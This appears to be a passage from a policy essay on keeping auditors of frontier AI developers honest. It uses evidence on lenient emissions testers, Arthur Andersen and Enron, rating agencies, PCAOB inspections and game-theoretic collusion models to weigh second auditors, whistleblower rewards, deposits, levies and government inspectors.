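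Accuracy pay is harder to transfer to AI auditing. With only five auditors, a rule that cuts the pay of the least accurate quarter would always punish someone, even if all five were honest and their accuracy differed only by chance. Auditors might also learn to copy the tests the back-checker usually runs instead of looking for risks it may have missed.

Random assignment would still work with five auditors, though less well. A developer would get the same auditor back about every five years and could seek favor with all five in the meantime. Auditors would also need time to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has a lot to learn about each client, but longer assignments would give the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly.

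### When inspectors compete for customers

Car owners in New York State can choose which garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra competitor, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

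The garages did this to protect their repair business and, as far as anyone knows, weren't taking cash for it. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a single car could bring in more than \$2,000 of service and repair work a year. An AI auditor might have the same hope of future work, on a much larger scale.

The study was observational, so busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways. But Bennett and colleagues found no such effect at sites that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. AI auditors may respond similarly, since most will be new and short of clients. Each additional competitor increased leniency up to about the sixth, and the first few had the largest effect. If AI auditing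 worked the same way, each auditor added between the first and the fifth would increase the pressure to be lenient.

Large firms with long client lists have failed too. When the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had more than 2,000 other listed clients. Enron had paid Andersen \$52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument the firm had far too much to lose to indulge one client. But Enron mattered much more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner who ran the account. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach \$100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to Enron's accounting, and the following month Andersen took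 him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

A jury then convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients had already left by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The threat of losing all future business was real, but it hadn't restrained the people who made the decisions. Andersen's collapse also left four large accounting firms instead of five. When prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, the attorney general said that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A regulator with five AI auditors would face the same problem.

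Credit-rating agencies had even fewer competitors. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and could switch to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad forecasting explains some of the downgrades, since few people expected house prices to fall so far. But Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

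### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The board could set standards, inspect a sample of each firm's audits, and fine or ban offenders. It inspected the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

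Inspections seem to make auditors more willing to report problems. Some countries wouldn't let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors on their territory, even those with clients listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its internal controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so other differences between them could explain part of this result.

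In 2023, two decades after inspections began, the board's inspectors still found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46% of the audits they examined. They deliberately picked some of the riskier audits, and a gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

Auditors can also corrupt inspections. In 2015, KPMG hired a PCAOB inspector who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board was about to inspect. Later lists came from someone still working at the board who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff reviewed the files for the listed audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the firm paid \$50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. The lists were useful because the board inspected only a sample of audits. An AI inspectorate could avoid that problem by examining every major audit, but it would have to recruit from the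 same few hundred people as the auditors and developers.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI like the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The PCAOB could compare each audit with detailed accounting rules, but an AI inspectorate would have to write most of its rules first. Until it did, it could catch an auditor that skipped the work more easily than one that did the work but reached a conclusion that suited the developer.

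### Paying an auditor to refuse

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses a bribe as a private contract between a supervisor and the person they supervise, made at the expense of their employer. The employer can prevent the bribe by outbidding it. For example, if a developer would pay \$100 million to suppress a bad finding, the employer can offer the auditor at least \$100 million to report it.

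Outbidding the bribe is expensive. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* by Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), the employer gains nothing by doing so, because everything it recovers goes to the auditor. A government might still find it worthwhile, since stopping a dangerous release could save the public far more than the release would earn the developer. But the auditor would then receive a large reward for reporting problems, and could invent them when risks are hard to measure. Bova's objection to bounties also applies, because the auditor earns nothing extra when the developer complies.

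The employer also can't tell which auditors need a reward to refuse bribes. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that it therefore has to reward honest auditors for refusing bribes they would have refused anyway. If nine in ten auditors are honest, nine-tenths of the rewards change nobody's behaviour, and tolerating some bribery may cost less than paying them.

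Punishing developers more heavily doesn't avoid this expense. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that a harsher penalty for the manager under audit raises the bribe the manager will offer, which makes bribery more expensive to prevent. If Illinois raised its maximum fine from \$1 million to \$50 million and did nothing about auditors, a clean report would be worth up to \$49 million more to a developer that had broken the rules.

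### Sending a second auditor

Hiring a second auditor can be much cheaper than outbidding the bribe. In the prisoner's dilemma model, two auditors examine the same company separately, and either may take a bribe. If their reports differ, the one that told the truth can prove it and gets a reward, while the other pays a penalty. Suppose a false report is worth \$100 million to a developer. The developer needs both auditors to lie, so it can't offer more than \$50 million each on average. The table shows what the auditors earn, in millions of dollars, if the developer offers each 40 and the reward and penalty are both 60.

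| | Second auditor tells the truth | Second auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor tells the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −20 |
| First auditor lies | −20, 60 | 40, 40 |

Telling the truth pays better whatever the other auditor does. The government then never has to pay the \$60 million, because neither auditor lies.

To save money, the government might send the second auditor only some of the time and make the penalty larger. Kofman and Lawarrée show that this can fail however large the penalty is. Suppose the government sends a second auditor after half of all clean reports, and neither auditor knows whether they are first or second. If each expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to pay the penalty, and a bribe of \$20 million each is enough to buy both.

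The proposed solution is to tell the second auditor, some of the time, that it is the second. It then knows that the first one lied and that it can collect the reward by saying so, which makes it too expensive to bribe. But if the government sends a second auditor half the time and informs it half the time, the reward has to exceed \$80 million. With a reward of \$85 million, the penalty must exceed \$215 million. No small AI auditor could pay that, and a prison sentence could replace the penalty only if a court could establish that the auditor had lied.

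The scheme also depends on the auditors not talking to each other and not expecting to meet again. Kofman and Lawarrée think this is reasonable when the employer can choose from a very large pool of auditors. Five AI auditors would know one another, and two of them could agree to share the bribes for years. The assumption that the truthful auditor can prove its case is just as doubtful for AI. If two honest auditors disagreed about a risk, a penalty of this size would ruin one of them, either for being mistaken or for being unable to prove it was right.

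### Rewards for whistleblowers

A bribe usually involves several people, and any of them can report it. Suppose ten people know about a bribe, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 18%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance that someone reports the bribe rises to 40%, and the auditor with \$45 million of future profit would refuse bribes of up to about \$18 million, instead of about \$8 million.

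The American government already pays for such reports in other fields. People who expose fraud against it can receive a share of the money it recovers. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that employees had exposed 41% of those in health care, where such rewards are often available, and 14% in industries where they aren't. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, but the gap is large. The SEC separately pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed \$1 million.

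The Illinois Act protects some whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Its maximum fine for a first violation is exactly \$1 million, so a state scheme with the SEC's threshold would pay nothing in that case. Without the threshold, the most anyone could receive would be \$300,000, which may not persuade an employee to report a developer whose shares have made them millions. The field is also so small that colleagues could often guess who had reported a violation, and the whistleblower would have few other places to work.

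Rewards do less to stop auditors from softening reports in the hope of future work, because an auditor who does this may never tell anyone.

### Deposits that auditors can lose

Collecting a deposit from auditors in advance prevents them from being unable to pay a fine later. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, the 2026 scheme in which panels of auditors vote on add-ons for AI agents, uses such deposits. An auditor on the losing side of a vote forfeits twice the basic reward for an audit. If someone later shows that an approved add-on is malicious, the auditors who approved it also forfeit money. Of that money, 30% goes to the whistleblower, 40% to the auditors who voted against approval, and the rest to the scheme's treasury.

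Its mathematical case for honesty assumes that the other auditors vote truthfully and that the bribe is smaller than the forfeit. Under those assumptions, taking the bribe obviously doesn't pay. But if a developer bribes three of the five auditors, as in the earlier example, and the basic reward is \$1 million, the two honest auditors lose \$2 million each. If the truth comes out later, the three corrupt auditors forfeit \$6 million, and the honest two share \$2.4 million of it. Each honest auditor is still down \$800,000, though their reputation scores improve.

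The bribe could also easily be larger than the forfeit. For the auditor with \$45 million of future profit and a 30% chance of exposure to refuse \$50 million, the deposit would have to be about \$122 million. A nonprofit with 20 staff couldn't raise that, so deposits on this scale would leave the work to a few rich firms.

Someone also has to decide when an auditor has forfeited its deposit. That is fairly simple if an add-on steals passwords, but much harder if an auditor judged a risk to be low and nothing has happened yet. In the second case, the auditor would want a court to decide.

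### Who pays for each layer, and who watches it

Every safeguard adds people who might take bribes themselves, or expenses that everyone would like someone else to cover.

| Added layer | Who could pay | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checkers | All developers, through a levy | Other inspectors, who repeat some of the back-checks |
| An inspectorate like the PCAOB | All developers, through a levy | The government; the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget |
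| A second auditor | All developers, through a levy | The first auditor |
| Whistleblowers | Offenders, through their fines | The agency or court that tests their claims |
| Whoever holds the deposits | Auditors, who have to tie up the money | The courts |

Checking the auditors needn't cost much. If inspectors repeat 20% of audits as back-checks, other inspectors repeat 20% of those back-checks, and so on forever, all the extra layers together cost 25% as much as the original audits. With six audits a year at \$1 million each, that is \$1.5 million a year. But six audits would lead to only about one back-check a year, and someone would check a back-checker only about once every four years, so layers that rely on such small samples would take years to catch anyone.

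The levy in the table deals with second-order free-riding in the same way as a punishment fund that also fines non-funders. Suppose each developer owes a levy $G$. If the state catches a non-payer with probability $c$, it collects the levy plus a fine $F$. Paying on time is cheaper if

$$c\,(G + F) > G.$$

Since the state knows which large developers have paid, the chance $c$ of catching one that hasn't should be close to 1, and even a small fine is enough. With a levy of \$2 million and a 90% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed about \$222,000. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a similar compulsory fee, which listed companies pay according to their market value.

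If a levy pays the auditors and a public body assigns them, an auditor no longer loses its client by writing an unfavourable report. This removes the most common reason to please a developer, which the punishment funds in the models didn't need to do. The PCAOB's fee doesn't remove that reason because it pays only for the inspectors. Gujarat's central fund did, but research money paid for it, so the trial doesn't show whether plants would have accepted a levy.

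A levy doesn't stop a developer from offering an auditor money or a job. It is also vulnerable to what happens in the umpire model, where people stop paying for checks once they seem unnecessary. A law can prevent one developer from leaving the fund, but after several years without a scandal, they can all ask the legislature to cut it.

### Private or government auditors

Governments could instead do the audits themselves. Government inspectors have no client to lose, and the law can give them a right of entry that doesn't depend on a contract. If there is only one inspectorate, a developer can't look for a more lenient one.

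But public inspectors can fail too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives two American examples involving AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems for years before measuring how accuracy varied between demographic groups, and did so only after outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem. It then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The Food and Drug Administration has relied largely on companies' own limited tests of medical AI. Neither agency took a bribe, but they didn't look closely enough, and missing a danger leaves the public unprotected even when the auditor is honest.

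Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed to keep up with frontier AI. Private firms can pay more and specialise, and several firms are likely to notice more than one would. Raji and colleagues add that understaffed agencies tend to inspect in response to complaints or signs of risk instead of inspecting everyone. There are only six large developers, though, so a government could audit all of them regularly if it could hire enough staff. Political pressure would still be a danger, since a government that wants its AI companies to win a race may not want its inspectors to slow them down.

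Who does the audit is a separate choice from who assigns and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, private firms did the audits under both systems, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80% when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. An AI regulator could copy that arrangement and use its own staff for the back-checks. A developer would then have to influence a private firm that wants more work and a public office that doesn't depend on audit fees, and the same favour is less likely to appeal to both.
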